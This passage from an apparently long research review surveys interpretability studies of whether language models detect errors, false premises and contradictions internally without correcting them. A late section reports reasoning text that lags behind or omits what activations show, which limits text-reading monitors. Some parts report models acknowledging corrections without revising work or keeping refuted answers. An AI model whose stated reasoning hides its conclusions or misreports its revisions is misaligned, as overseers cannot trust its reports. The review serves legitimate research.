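The layer at which the signal appears favours the second explanation, at least in part. Before the first layer, the vector at the last token encodes only that token, and a probe there has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. After one layer, the AUROC has already risen by between 0.38 and 0.41, most of the way to its maximum. Goel and colleagues infer that the signal comes from computation rather than token identity, but the first layer's attention could produce the jump by copying the identity of earlier tokens to the last position. One layer also allows very little computation for checking a multiplication.

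Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the idea that the model recognised an error. When they averaged the vectors over the whole prompt instead of taking the last one, the probe reached an AUROC of about 0.91 before the first layer. The model has not computed anything at that point, so the average can reflect only which tokens the text contains. A method that ignores word order and does no arithmetic can therefore achieve much of the near-perfect detection.

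Goel and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they kept all versions of a problem together in either the training or the test data, which changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. In the second, more demanding control, they trained the probe on four kinds of error and tested it on the fifth. Every score stayed above 0.91. Scores reached 1.00 for wrong units and magnitude errors, and ranged from 0.916 to 0.992 for off-by-one errors, the least conspicuous kind.

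This rules out a probe that has memorised a signature for each kind of error, such as an extra zero, but not one that detects a surface property all five kinds share. The script drew prices, rates and percentages from fixed lists, so correct results may tend to be rounder or more familiar than corrupted ones. For example, adding one to a round number makes it less round. A better control would use the same number as a correct intermediate answer in one problem and a wrong one in another. If the signal depends only on the number's tokens, the AUROC should then drop to 0.5.

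*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for caution. It tested whether four small models could tell if short worked solutions to arithmetic problems were valid. Each pair contained a solution with one wrong number and the same solution without the error. Qwen-2.5-1.5B classified about 60 percent of pairs correctly. When the same wrong number appeared twice, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", its accuracy fell to 12 percent. The other models also had great difficulty with such errors.

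Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the checking to attention heads in the lower and middle layers that respond when two written numbers match. They patched the activations of six of these heads from a solution with mismatched numbers into a solution with a repeated error. The model then caught many more of the repeated errors.

All four models could give the right sum every time, but a linear probe could read it only from the higher layers, after the check had run. Copying activations from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B back to layer 1 raised its accuracy on repeated errors by about 81 points. So these models had the information needed to reject the solution, but it became available too late for the check, which compared two pieces of text. Nobody has tested whether the same heads supply the signal in the experiments by Goel and colleagues.

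### Conflicts with parametric knowledge

Conflicts between a passage and a model's memory produce a different pattern across layers. In the experiments of *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Llama3-8B first answered each question without a passage, which showed what it could recall. It then received a passage that either supported or contradicted its answer. The experiments used a probe at the last token of the prompt, before the model generated any text, to predict which kind of passage it had received.

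The probe performed at chance in the first layers. Its accuracy began to rise around layer 8, peaked at about 90 percent in layers 13 and 14, and then fell slightly. A second probe, trained only on contradicting passages, predicted which source the model would follow. Its accuracy peaked at layer 16 or 17, depending on the model and dataset. In Llama2-7B, the first probe also peaked in an earlier layer than the second.

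The late rise is better evidence of a real conflict than a signal after one layer would be, because a model has to retrieve its memory before it can register that a passage contradicts it, and retrieval takes several layers. But a swapped name could also clash with the rest of the passage, and detecting that would take several layers too. The experiment used the model's own recalled answer to define which passages were contradictory, but it had no control in which the same passage contradicts one model's memory and agrees with another's.

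The order of the two peaks is only weak evidence that detection comes before the choice of source, because the second probe improves from the first layer onward and the peaks are only two or three layers apart. The probes also learned different tasks, and a harder task may need later layers for reasons unrelated to any decision.

Between layers 20 and 30, Llama3-8B's activity was also spread more unevenly across the numbers in each activation vector when it answered from the passage than when it answered from memory.

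*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) intervenes on this kind of signal. It subtracts the model's average activations on prompts without a conflict from those on prompts with one, then adds a multiple of the difference to the activations at the last token. The sign of the multiple determines whether this pushes the model toward the answer in the passage or the one in its memory. The difference can therefore influence which source the model follows, although it may also reflect other ways the two sets of prompts differ.

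### Questions with false premises

A question can contradict the facts implicitly. For example, "Why did Einstein fail mathematics at school?" falsely assumes that he failed, and an answer that accepts this premise repeats the error. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters register such premises, using 1,000 real questions from a Reddit forum, half of which had a false premise.

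The models' confidence in their answers, measured by the average log-probability of the words, was almost useless for telling questions with sound premises from those with unsound ones (AUROC 0.49 to 0.58). Asking a model directly whether the premise was sound gave 0.64 to 0.67 on four models and 0.43 on the fifth, which labelled nearly every question sound. Linear probes trained on the activations scored 0.69 to 0.73, and a simpler method based on the difference between the two groups' average activations scored 0.74 to 0.78.

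The activations thus contain some information that the answers do not reveal, but the signal is moderate. A classifier that only counted the words in the question reached 0.59. On an older benchmark, where the answerable and unanswerable questions came from different sources, Wagner's probes scored 0.97 to 0.99, but counting words alone scored 0.87. Most of the probes' performance there came from how the benchmark was built, and the arithmetic traces may have the same problem.

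Wagner then tested whether the models' answers reflected the signal, using 120 questions of each kind that the probe had not been trained on. Under an ordinary prompt, Llama-3.1-8B explicitly challenged none of the false premises. When the prompt told it to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74 percent of them, but also 57 percent of the sound questions. Given the same instruction, Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76 percent of the false premises and 78 percent of the sound questions. The instruction made the models object more often but did not make them noticeably better at distinguishing false premises from sound ones.

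Wagner next used the probe to decide which questions should get the instruction. With the probe set to select about a third of them, Llama challenged 42 percent of the false premises and 14 percent of the sound questions. Selecting the same number at random gave 26 and 20 percent. About a quarter of the questions in the source data have a false premise. At that rate, half of the questions Llama challenged would have a false premise if the probe chose which ones got the instruction, compared with 30 percent if every question got it.

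The models' challenges were not always correct, though. With the instruction, an automatic check against reference corrections confirmed a correct challenge for only 47 percent of the false premises for Llama and 61 percent for Qwen. Some of the unconfirmed challenges were confident statements of a new falsehood, and others may have been correct but missed by the check.

A moderate signal could mean that a model often lacks the relevant fact. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) isolates cases where the model has it. For 134 of 300 false premises, Qwen3.5-9B corrected the premise when it appeared alone but went along with it inside a task request. The model could correct all 134, so the wording of the request determined whether it did.

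Training models to reason before they answer has reduced the problem only a little. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) found that reasoning models were 2 to 11 percent more accurate than models without such training, but still failed to challenge 26 to 42 percent of false presuppositions.

### Signals of error that do not lead to recovery

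Whereas the arithmetic probe learned to recognise planted errors, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained theirs to predict whether a model's own written solution to a mathematics problem reached the right answer. On 200 new problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B scored an AUROC of 0.95. The model's stated confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. A probe trained for the purpose can therefore predict failure from activations, so the near-chance result of Goel and colleagues should not be generalised.

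The 0.95 is the best of the five results on new problems. The others ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. Yuan and colleagues also report that a text classifier scored only 0.59, but it relied on word frequencies and saw just the first step of each solution. The fair comparison is with a probe on the first step, which scored 0.79. They call the gap between the probe and the text classifier "genuine concealment", but the data don't establish this, because the model may not be hiding a signal that a simple text classifier misses.

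Much of the signal may reflect how hard a problem is rather than whether the solution at hand contains a mistake. To control for difficulty, Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's average error score was 0.28 for right solutions and 0.48 for wrong ones, a real but moderate difference. For Qwen2.5-14B, the scores were 0.45 and 0.50.

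Yuan and colleagues tried several ways of turning detection into better answers:

- Steering away from the probe's error direction raised accuracy by at most 4 points, and strong steering lowered the 3B model's accuracy by 6.
- Choosing the best of 12 solutions by probe score gave the 3B model 62 percent, compared with 75 percent for a majority vote. At least one of the 12 was right in 88 percent of cases.
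- Asking the model to revise its solutions lowered accuracy by 3 points. Even when only the solutions that really were wrong triggered a revision, accuracy rose by just 1 point.
- Patching in activations from a right solution cut the 3B model's accuracy from 65 to 35 percent, and one blended version cut it to zero.

They conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal. The patching result cannot support that conclusion, because an intervention that destroys a model's output can't show what the original activations did. Another result suggests that the signal does have a causal role. Subtracting the error direction raised accuracy from 33 to 47 percent on a small set of problems that the 7B model sometimes solved. The revision result is more informative, because it shows that telling the model to try again rarely helps, even when the error signal is always correct.

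*What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) reports a similar obstacle with a gentler intervention. When a probe rated a partial solution as doubtful, the model generated a question about its own work, received an answer (usually from another copy of itself) and rewrote the step. In the most selective version, which also used a separate model to grade the steps, about half of the flagged solutions were wrong, but accuracy on flagged problems rose by only 0.22 points.

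The average combines large changes in both directions. The intervention raised accuracy by 19.3 points on the 28 problems that the model had got wrong in all five earlier attempts, but lowered it by 13.8 points on the 135 problems it had got right all five times. Being asked a question seems to act as a sign of doubt, whether or not the doubt is justified. Luo and colleagues link this to earlier findings that models change their minds more readily when they are underconfident.

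It is also unclear how much of the error signal is hidden, because a probe can be highly accurate and still add little to what the output already shows. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measures how much activations improve a detector that already uses information from the output. Activations raised its AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On questions about whether an identifier exists, where the detector was already near its ceiling, the gains were 0.002 and 0.004.

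### Detecting, judging and acting

A contradiction can improve a model's answer only if the model detects that two pieces of information conflict, identifies which is wrong, and answers accordingly. Evidence that a model does one of these does not show that it does the next. A conflict between a passage and a model's memory is symmetrical, so a probe that detects it can give the same reading whichever of the two the model treats as correct. The reading therefore does not show that any internal belief has changed.

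To show that a model has judged its own answer, researchers would have to find either the right answer or an assessment of the stated one in its activations. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) came close to this in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, using three-digit additions in Gemma 2 2B. They trained one set of probes to read the first digit of the model's answer and another to read the first digit of the correct sum. Both sets were more than 90 percent accurate on a dataset in which half the model's answers were wrong.

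Sun and colleagues checked whether the probes might have done the addition themselves. The two numbers being added were almost perfectly readable at layer 5, but the correct sum became readable only in much deeper layers, so the model's own computation must have contributed to it. Sun and colleagues describe what the probes recover as partial, noisy information about the result, which is weaker than a settled judgement that the answer is wrong. Still, when they used the probes to choose which steps of a longer solution the model should redo, the model corrected up to 11 percent of the wrong steps without introducing errors into any of the right ones.

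Models sometimes correct an error without mentioning it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models. In 55 to 78 percent of grade-school problems, the reasoning carried the error through to a wrong conclusion, but the final answer was right. This also happened when the researchers hid the question, so the models were not simply solving the problem from scratch. Steering the models along a direction that distinguished these recoveries from ordinary runs made them better at finding mistakes.

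Recovery was much rarer when the mistakes were the models' own. In the 8B model, 17.5 percent of unaltered runs on the same problems had wrong reasoning, and only about one in nine of those reached the right final answer. A planted error usually replaces a step that the model can do, but its own mistakes tend to occur where it can't produce the right answer. Experiments with planted errors may therefore overstate how well a model can correct itself. Models also have difficulty retracting an answer they have already given.

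Most of the evidence concerns detection. Goel and colleagues and *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* use probes that distinguish contexts with a conflict from those without one. Yuan and colleagues use a probe that predicts whether an answer is wrong, but much of its success could come from detecting how difficult the problem is. When a probe detects a conflict or error and the answer stays the same, the model may have changed its belief without expressing it. It may equally have registered an irregularity in the text without evaluating the answer.

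## Why a model stands by an answer it could correct

Llama-3.1-8B may answer "Hillary Clinton" when asked to name a politician born in New York City. It can correctly answer "Chicago" when asked in a separate conversation where Clinton was born. The model usually doesn't correct its first answer, even though it can recall the fact that refutes it.

The model may recognise that the answer is wrong and not say so. Or its internal belief at that moment may still favour Clinton, because it has not applied what it can recall about her birthplace. A truth probe could help tell these explanations apart. If models silently recognise their errors, the probe should give wrong answers low scores even when the model keeps them. If the internal belief still favours the answer, the probe should give low scores mainly to answers the model later takes back.

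### Wrong answers the model has the facts to reject

In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo2-7B. The models made these mistakes themselves, unlike the planted errors in arithmetic. The researchers also checked that each model could recall the facts needed to reject its mistakes.

The researchers sampled answers to two kinds of question. One asks for a person with a given profession and birthplace. The other asks for a child of a named parent, such as Joe Jackson, which is hard because models can name a celebrity's parents more easily than the parents' celebrity child. For each answer, the researchers asked the model verification questions, such as where the person was born. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's own replies contradicted the original question. They then gave the model the question with the answer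 already in place, as if the model had just written it, and let it continue. They call these collections continuation datasets. Llama's test set of birthplace questions has 601 wrong and 601 right answers.

They define a retraction as an immediate acknowledgement that the answer is wrong or does not meet the user's requirements, whether or not the model then finds a better one. The table gives retraction recall, the percentage of wrong answers that each model retracted.

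| Model | Birthplace questions | Parent questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.8 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.2 | 2.9 |
| Olmo2-7B | 13.2 | 1.5 |

On the birthplace questions, 88 to 99 percent of the retractions concerned wrong answers, so the models seldom took back a right one.

Model size and question wording both affect how often a model retracts a wrong answer. Llama-3.1-70B retracted 53 percent of its wrong answers to birthplace questions. The 8B model's rate rose to 46 percent when the question began "Can you name" and fell to 6 percent when it ended "Just name one". Asking for just one name probably discourages further comment, so the lack of a retraction is weak evidence about what the model believes.

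Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which often retract their answers ("Wait, no") but also explore alternatives unnecessarily. Their findings therefore apply to models that answer straight away.

### What the activations favour when the answer ends

For each layer, Yang and Jia trained a linear probe on 2,400 question-answer pairs from three other datasets. Half the answers were right, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the wrong ones. The probes used the activations just after the answer, and their training data contained no retractions.

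On the continuation datasets, the probes were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. From the middle layers onward, they were much better at predicting whether the model would retract an answer, and they gave low scores to the answers it retracted. The other two models showed the same pattern on the birthplace questions. In Llama-3.1-70B, the probes predicted retraction only moderately well, but still better than they predicted correctness.

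The results favour the explanation that the model's belief at that moment still supports the answer it keeps. Truth probes often fail on unfamiliar material, which could explain why they predict correctness poorly. But they do predict retraction, which they could not do if they had failed completely.

Low scores do not simply reflect uncertainty. Yang and Jia tried to predict Llama's retractions from the spread of its word probabilities and from how much its answers varied across five attempts. These measures gave AUROCs of 0.505 to 0.533, barely better than guessing.

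To test whether the probed direction affects behaviour, they subtracted the average activations after wrong answers from those after right ones. At each chosen layer $\ell$, they added or subtracted a multiple of this difference at the last token of the answer:

$$v_\ell = \bar{h}_\ell^{\,\text{right}} - \bar{h}_\ell^{\,\text{wrong}}, \qquad h'_\ell = h_\ell \pm \alpha v_\ell.$$

Steering the three models toward disbelief made them retract 70 to 93 percent of their wrong answers, compared with 0 to 3 percent when they were steered toward belief.

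Steering toward disbelief also made the models retract right answers. On Llama's birthplace questions, the share of retracted answers that were wrong fell from 90 to 52 percent. The steered model retracted about 557 of the 601 wrong answers and 523 of the 601 right ones. This is to be expected from a general push toward disbelief, which does not help the model use what it can recall to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

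The probe's direction may also represent something other than belief. Processing a false answer may trigger internal activity that leads to an objection, and a probe trained on such answers could detect that activity. Such a probe would predict retraction better than correctness, and steering along its direction would produce retractions, as Yang and Jia found. Leaving retractions out of the training data does not rule this out. A stronger test would check whether steering also changes other things that depend on the belief, such as what the model later infers from the answer.

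An experiment on mathematics comes closer to such a test. Yang and Jia took 188 grade-school problems that Llama-3.1-8B had got wrong and steered the model's activations around the first mistake. Steering toward disbelief led to a correct final answer in 37.8 percent of cases, compared with 17.6 percent for steering toward belief, so part of the gain comes from simply disturbing the computation. The remaining 20-point difference suggests that the direction influences later reasoning as well as the wording of an objection.

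### From disbelief to a retraction

Yang and Jia find that steering affects retraction partly by changing whether the model continues writing after it answers. Without steering, Llama stopped immediately after the name in 74 percent of the birthplace examples. Steering toward disbelief cut this to 0.2 percent, and steering toward belief raised it to 99 percent. When the model continues, it often adds details such as the person's birthplace, which can expose a conflict with its answer.

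To prevent early stopping, the researchers added the word "is" after the name. This alone raised Llama's retraction recall on the birthplace questions from 25.8 to 57.4 percent. In these models, a later token cannot change the activations at an earlier one, so the internal state at the end of the name was the same in both versions. So for roughly a third of the wrong answers, whether the model retracted depended on whether it had to keep writing. Either it already had a doubt that it would not otherwise have stated, or it formed one as it continued. This weakens Yang and Jia's claim that a model retracts only when it already believes its answer is wrong.

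Early stopping does not fully explain why models fail to retract wrong answers. Adding "is" after the answer made almost no difference when Llama was asked about people's parents. Qwen and Olmo stopped right after the name in only 0.3 and 6 percent of birthplace examples, respectively, yet they still retracted few wrong answers.

The second effect is on attention. An attention weight determines how much a later token takes from an earlier one, and a value vector is the content it takes. Steering toward disbelief slightly increased the attention weight on the answer and changed the answer's value vectors. Yang and Jia copied the weights and the value vectors separately from steered runs into unsteered ones, with "is" in place. The table shows Llama's retraction recall in percent.

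| Change to the unsteered run | Birthplace questions | Parent questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 14.3 |
| Attention weights copied | 59.4 | 15.7 |
| Value vectors copied | 97.8 | 55.7 |
| Full steering instead of copying | 97.2 | 82.3 |

The value vectors account for all of steering's effect on the birthplace questions and more than half of it on the parent questions. So steering works mainly by changing the information the answer passes on, rather than by making the model attend more to the answer.

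Yang and Jia also fine-tuned the models to follow right answers with "is the correct answer" and wrong ones with "is not the correct answer". The share of its wrong answers that Llama retracted rose to 84.5 percent on new birthplace questions and 90.3 percent on new parent questions. On the birthplace questions, it also retracted more right answers, so the share of its retractions that were of wrong answers fell from 90 to 78 percent.

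The original steering vectors still worked on the fine-tuned models. Steering toward belief reduced Llama's recall on the birthplace questions to 28.5 percent, and steering toward disbelief raised it to 100 percent. The original probes, without retraining, tracked correctness better than they had before fine-tuning. Yang and Jia conclude that fine-tuning gave the models more accurate internal beliefs. The training format always required a verdict straight after the name, so the models may instead have learned to prepare that verdict earlier. Either way, they made better use of facts they could already retrieve.

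### When the model can see its earlier answer

An answer can also become harder to change once it is part of the conversation. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* tests this by hiding a model's earlier answer from it, which researchers cannot do with a person who remembers answering.

The model first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. A second prompt either showed its choice or replaced it with "xx", then offered advice from a fictional model with a stated accuracy of 50 to 100 percent, in steps of ten. The advice agreed with the first choice, contradicted it or was blank. Combining these options gave 36 conditions. Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each condition, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o answered 500, and o1-preview answered 150.

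Gemma 3 12B changed its choice in 32.5 percent of cases when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 percent when it was visible. When the advice contradicted its choice, it switched in 85.0 and 39.2 percent of cases, respectively. Seeing the answer raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the answer hidden and no advice, average confidence was almost exactly correct, so hiding the answer removed the increase.

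Random sampling alone can make two attempts at the same question differ, so not every change in the hidden condition was a considered change of mind. With no advice, GPT-4o switched answers in 35.2 percent of cases when its first answer was hidden but only 0.7 percent when it was visible, even though seeing that answer gave it no new evidence about the city.

Three further experiments with Gemma 3 12B narrow down the cause:

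- In a task of picking the even number from a pair, the researchers replaced the model's answer with a wrong one. It changed the displayed answer in 74.5 percent of cases, compared with 8.8 percent when they showed its own correct answer. So it was not simply copying what it saw.
- The researchers invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the model did not have to rely on memory. It still changed its choice less often when its answer was visible (17.2 percent) than when it was hidden (33.2 percent).
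- They told the model that the first answer came from another model. It then changed the answer about equally often whether it was visible (33.2 percent) or hidden (31.3 percent). The effect therefore depends on presenting the answer as the model's own.

The other models also changed their answers less often when those answers were visible. o1-preview, a reasoning model of the kind Yang and Jia excluded, changed its answer 18.1 percent of the time with the answer visible and 42.6 percent with it hidden. But the effect can be small when advice contradicts the model's answer. In that case, GPT-4o switched 83.8 percent of the time with its answer visible and 87.9 percent with it hidden.

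Gemma 3 12B gave too much weight both to its own answers and to advice that contradicted them. When its answer was hidden, contradictory advice moved its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule would, while supporting advice moved it 1.10 times as far.

These results fit the view that a model keeps its answer because it still favours that answer. However, the confidence figures come from output probabilities, not activations, so a high probability of repeating an answer could reflect a tendency toward consistency rather than a stronger belief that the answer is true.

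### Refuted answers in longer conversations

In *The Cost of Conversation*, Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) measured how often models repeat an answer that new information has ruled out. They gave 18 models questions about short videos, such as which object the user was thinking of, and revealed the clues one turn at a time. The video frames remained available throughout.

On some turns, a new clue contradicted an answer that had fitted all the earlier clues. The 14 open-weight models repeated the refuted answer on 29 to 65 percent of these turns. The rates were 29.4 percent for GPT-4.1, 22.4 percent for o3, 20.7 percent for Grok-4.3 and 14.7 percent for GPT-5.4, which ran with its reasoning turned off. Some of these repetitions may be failures of vision, because a model that misses a collision in the video cannot tell that a clue about the collision rules out its answer.

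Models were also less likely to drop a wrong answer the more often they had repeated it. On average, they revised it on the next turn in 61.5 percent of cases after giving it once, but in only 23.5 percent after giving it four or more times in a row. Hard questions produce longer runs of wrong answers, so this comparison alone cannot show that repeating an answer makes a model more likely to keep it.

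Editing the conversations gives better evidence. Suresh and colleagues tested six models, and when they deleted each model's earlier replies but kept the user's clues, accuracy rose by 2.4 to 12.1 points in all six. Replacing the replies with a consistent wrong guess lowered accuracy by 2.2 points for GPT-4.1 and by up to 28.9 points for the others.

Telling a model that its earlier answer was incorrect often helped less than hiding its earlier replies. On a smaller set of questions, the user gave this correction before the last clue. It raised accuracy by 11.3 points for InternVL3.5-8B but only 2.7 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-4.1, too little to distinguish from no effect. LLaVA-Video-7B gained 1 point from the correction and 22 points when the researchers hid its earlier replies.

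### Observations that move a belief too little

An agent, a model that takes actions in an environment, can also fail to respond to what it observes. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that finds a knife on a countertop and then reasons that it still needs to look for one. They collected 100 such cases from agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. Some agents had learned from example solutions and others by reinforcement learning.

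Wang and colleagues say they "probe" the agent's beliefs, but their probe is a question put to the model, not a reading of its activations. They add a yes-or-no question, such as whether a key is in a box, to the agent's history $h$, and compare the scores $\ell$ that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word. They then subtract the same comparison made without any history:

$$\beta = [\ell_{\text{yes}}(h) - \ell_{\text{no}}(h)] - [\ell_{\text{yes}}(\varnothing) - \ell_{\text{no}}(\varnothing)].$$

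The sign is flipped where necessary so that a positive value always favours the true state of the environment. This value measures how strongly the model leans toward a stated answer, so it cannot detect a belief that the model's answers do not express.

The average value was near zero before the agent acted. After the action but before the observation, it was strongly negative, meaning the agent had formed a wrong expectation. The observation raised the value slightly, but it stayed negative. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. It resembles the threshold explanation, in which new evidence moves a belief but not far enough to change the answer.

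This result is less surprising given how Wang and colleagues selected their cases. They chose ones in which the agent's reasoning had ignored the observation, so the agent was likely to answer a question about it wrongly too. Still, the agents tended to make the same error in their answers and actions, rather than report the right state when asked and then act on the wrong one.

When the researchers added a plain description of the true state to the prompt, the value became positive and the agents completed more tasks, so they could use the information in that form. The test does not show why the observation itself had so little effect, because the added description both repeated the information and made it more prominent.

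Wang and colleagues also had agents predict the result of each action, compare the prediction with the observation, and write down an updated belief before acting again. This raised the success rate of their best agent trained by reinforcement learning from 70.8 to 79.1 percent on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks. DeepSeek V3.2, which used the method without extra training, improved less, from 47.6 to 49.8 percent. Prompting DeepSeek to reflect several times instead used more reasoning tokens but gave only 46.3 percent, so the benefit did not come from extra reasoning alone.

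### Corrections acknowledged but not carried out

A model can also accept a correction in words but leave the affected work unchanged. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using writing, planning and coding tasks in which the user made an ambiguous request and later clarified it. For example, a user might ask for help with a memo for a "review", which the model takes to be a board meeting. When the user explains that the memo is for engineers investigating a failed launch, the model may add the causes of the failure but keep the tone of a board presentation.

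| Task | Acknowledged the correction | Revised the work |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 84.0% | 94.3% |
| Planning | 96.4% | 93.3% |
| Coding | 93.5% | 86.4% |

If both columns cover the same responses, between 7 and 14 percent of the coding responses acknowledged the correction without revising the work, and at least 10 percent of the writing responses revised the work without acknowledging the correction. Whether a response acknowledges a correction is therefore an unreliable sign of whether it makes the revision. The figures depend on an automatic judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the two models in the study.

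Even revised work can retain traces of the original misunderstanding. Lin and colleagues found the most traces in code, where an early assumption can shape the interfaces and data structures that the rest of the code depends on. The order of information also affected success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 50.0 percent of tasks when the clarification came before the ambiguous request and 42.8 percent when it came after. Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rates were 55.4 and 45.7 percent.

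In a small follow-up, Lin and colleagues told the model to discard its earlier assumptions and redo the work from the clarified request. The success rate rose from 17.5 to 27.5 percent, and the judge found no traces of the old interpretation.

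## Reasoning text that lags behind or omits what the model has concluded

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, so a belief can show in three places: the activations, the written reasoning and the final answer. An update can appear in one of these and be missing from another. The activations may already encode an answer while the written reasoning is still comparing options. The model may write in its reasoning that a question contradicts itself, then answer as if it did not. The activations may also register something that appears in neither the reasoning nor the answer, as happened with the planted arithmetic errors.

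### Answers that show in the activations first

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, measured how early a reasoning model's final answer becomes predictable. They studied two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 120 billion, on multiple-choice questions with four options. At many points in the reasoning, they predicted the final answer in three ways:

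- An attention probe read the activations of all the tokens so far. It learns how much weight to give each token and outputs a probability for each option. Ordinary linear probes, which read one token at a time, performed near chance.
- Forced answering cut the reasoning off and made the model choose an option immediately.
- A monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option the model had settled on, or replied that the text did not yet show one.

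On MMLU-Redux, where most questions need only recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the monitor was. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began much lower and improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarise this contrast by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose during the reasoning. A difference near zero between the monitor's rate and that of the probe or forced answers means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as they did.

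| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, graduate science | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, recall | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, graduate science | 0.227 | 0.185 |

GPT-OSS's reasoning text therefore lagged on hard questions too, though less than on easy ones. Using a smaller model had a similar effect to asking harder questions. In a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1, the probe's accuracy started near chance on the recall questions and improved mostly in the second half of the reasoning, presumably because the small model had to work out what the large one could recall.

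Some lag is unavoidable because the probe can use the activations from the question before the model has written anything for the monitor to read. A model that can recall the answer immediately will be ahead of its own text, however faithfully the text reports its reasoning. A lag that lasts is more informative. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence in one option was above 90 percent from the first step and did not change.

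Boppana and colleagues call such text performative. They trained their probe to predict the model's final answer, so it cannot reveal a belief that the final answer contradicts. They measured a delay that ends when the model answers, whereas an unexpressed update never reaches the answer.

### Changes of mind and early stopping

Reasoning text often contains apparent changes of mind, such as "Wait" followed by a new approach. Boppana and colleagues tested whether these coincide with uncertainty in the activations. In 215 of R1's 522 responses to recall questions, the probe's confidence stayed at 90 percent or more throughout. About 2.0 percent of the steps in those responses contained backtracking, a sudden realisation or a reconsideration, compared with 4.5 percent in the other responses.

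In their figures, these events are about twice as common when the probe is less confident, which is weaker than their claim that the events occur almost exclusively in responses with large belief shifts. Harder questions could explain both the lower confidence and the extra backtracking.

The timing is even less clear. On recall questions, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a jump in the probe's reading as at other times, but this pattern disappeared on the graduate questions. In GPT-OSS, the text tended to change before the probe's reading did. The results also depended on how many steps the researchers counted, so a "Wait" in the text does not show when the belief changed. The text and the probe's reading can still change together in individual cases, as they did on a question about Python, where R1 leaned toward the answer for Python 2 until it considered Python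 3.

Boppana and colleagues also used the probe to end the reasoning early. This saved up to 80 percent of R1's tokens on the recall questions and 30 percent on the graduate ones, with accuracy similar to that of full reasoning. At particular confidence thresholds, it saved 68 and 50 percent while keeping 97 percent of the original performance. Most of the omitted text therefore made no difference to the result, but some did. The 3 percent loss is a net figure, so the omitted text may have corrected more answers than that and made others wrong.

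Recall questions might exaggerate the effect because they hardly need reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, excluded questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning. They studied three models of 14 to 26 billion parameters on mathematics, logic and science. After each sentence $i$ of the reasoning, they forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence in it, $p_i$. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

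$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

Forcing an answer matters because, as *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) points out, a deterministic model that continues from the middle of its reasoning will reproduce the same text and answer, which shows nothing about early commitment.

In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so confidence tended to jump rather than rise gradually. The jump came 43 to 68 percent of the way through the reasoning in that model, but only 13 to 23 percent of the way through in Gemma 4. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than the difficulty of the task, in contrast to Boppana and colleagues. Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b often gave a different answer with high confidence and later revised it, so at least this part of the reasoning helped determine the answer.

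### Decisions about tools

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained linear probes to predict whether two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call a tool, such as a search function, or reply directly. They tested each model on two benchmarks. Before the models had written any reasoning, the probes scored an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The scores dropped when the models were about 5 percent of the way through their reasoning and recovered by the end. The probes' prediction before the reasoning matched their prediction at the end more than 80 percent of the time.

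Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered the models with the difference between average activations before tool calls and before direct replies. The strongest steering flipped 11 to 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions.

One user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" when its only tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it could not play music. With steering, it wrote that the user wanted music, not a volume change, but still called the tool and set the volume to 100.

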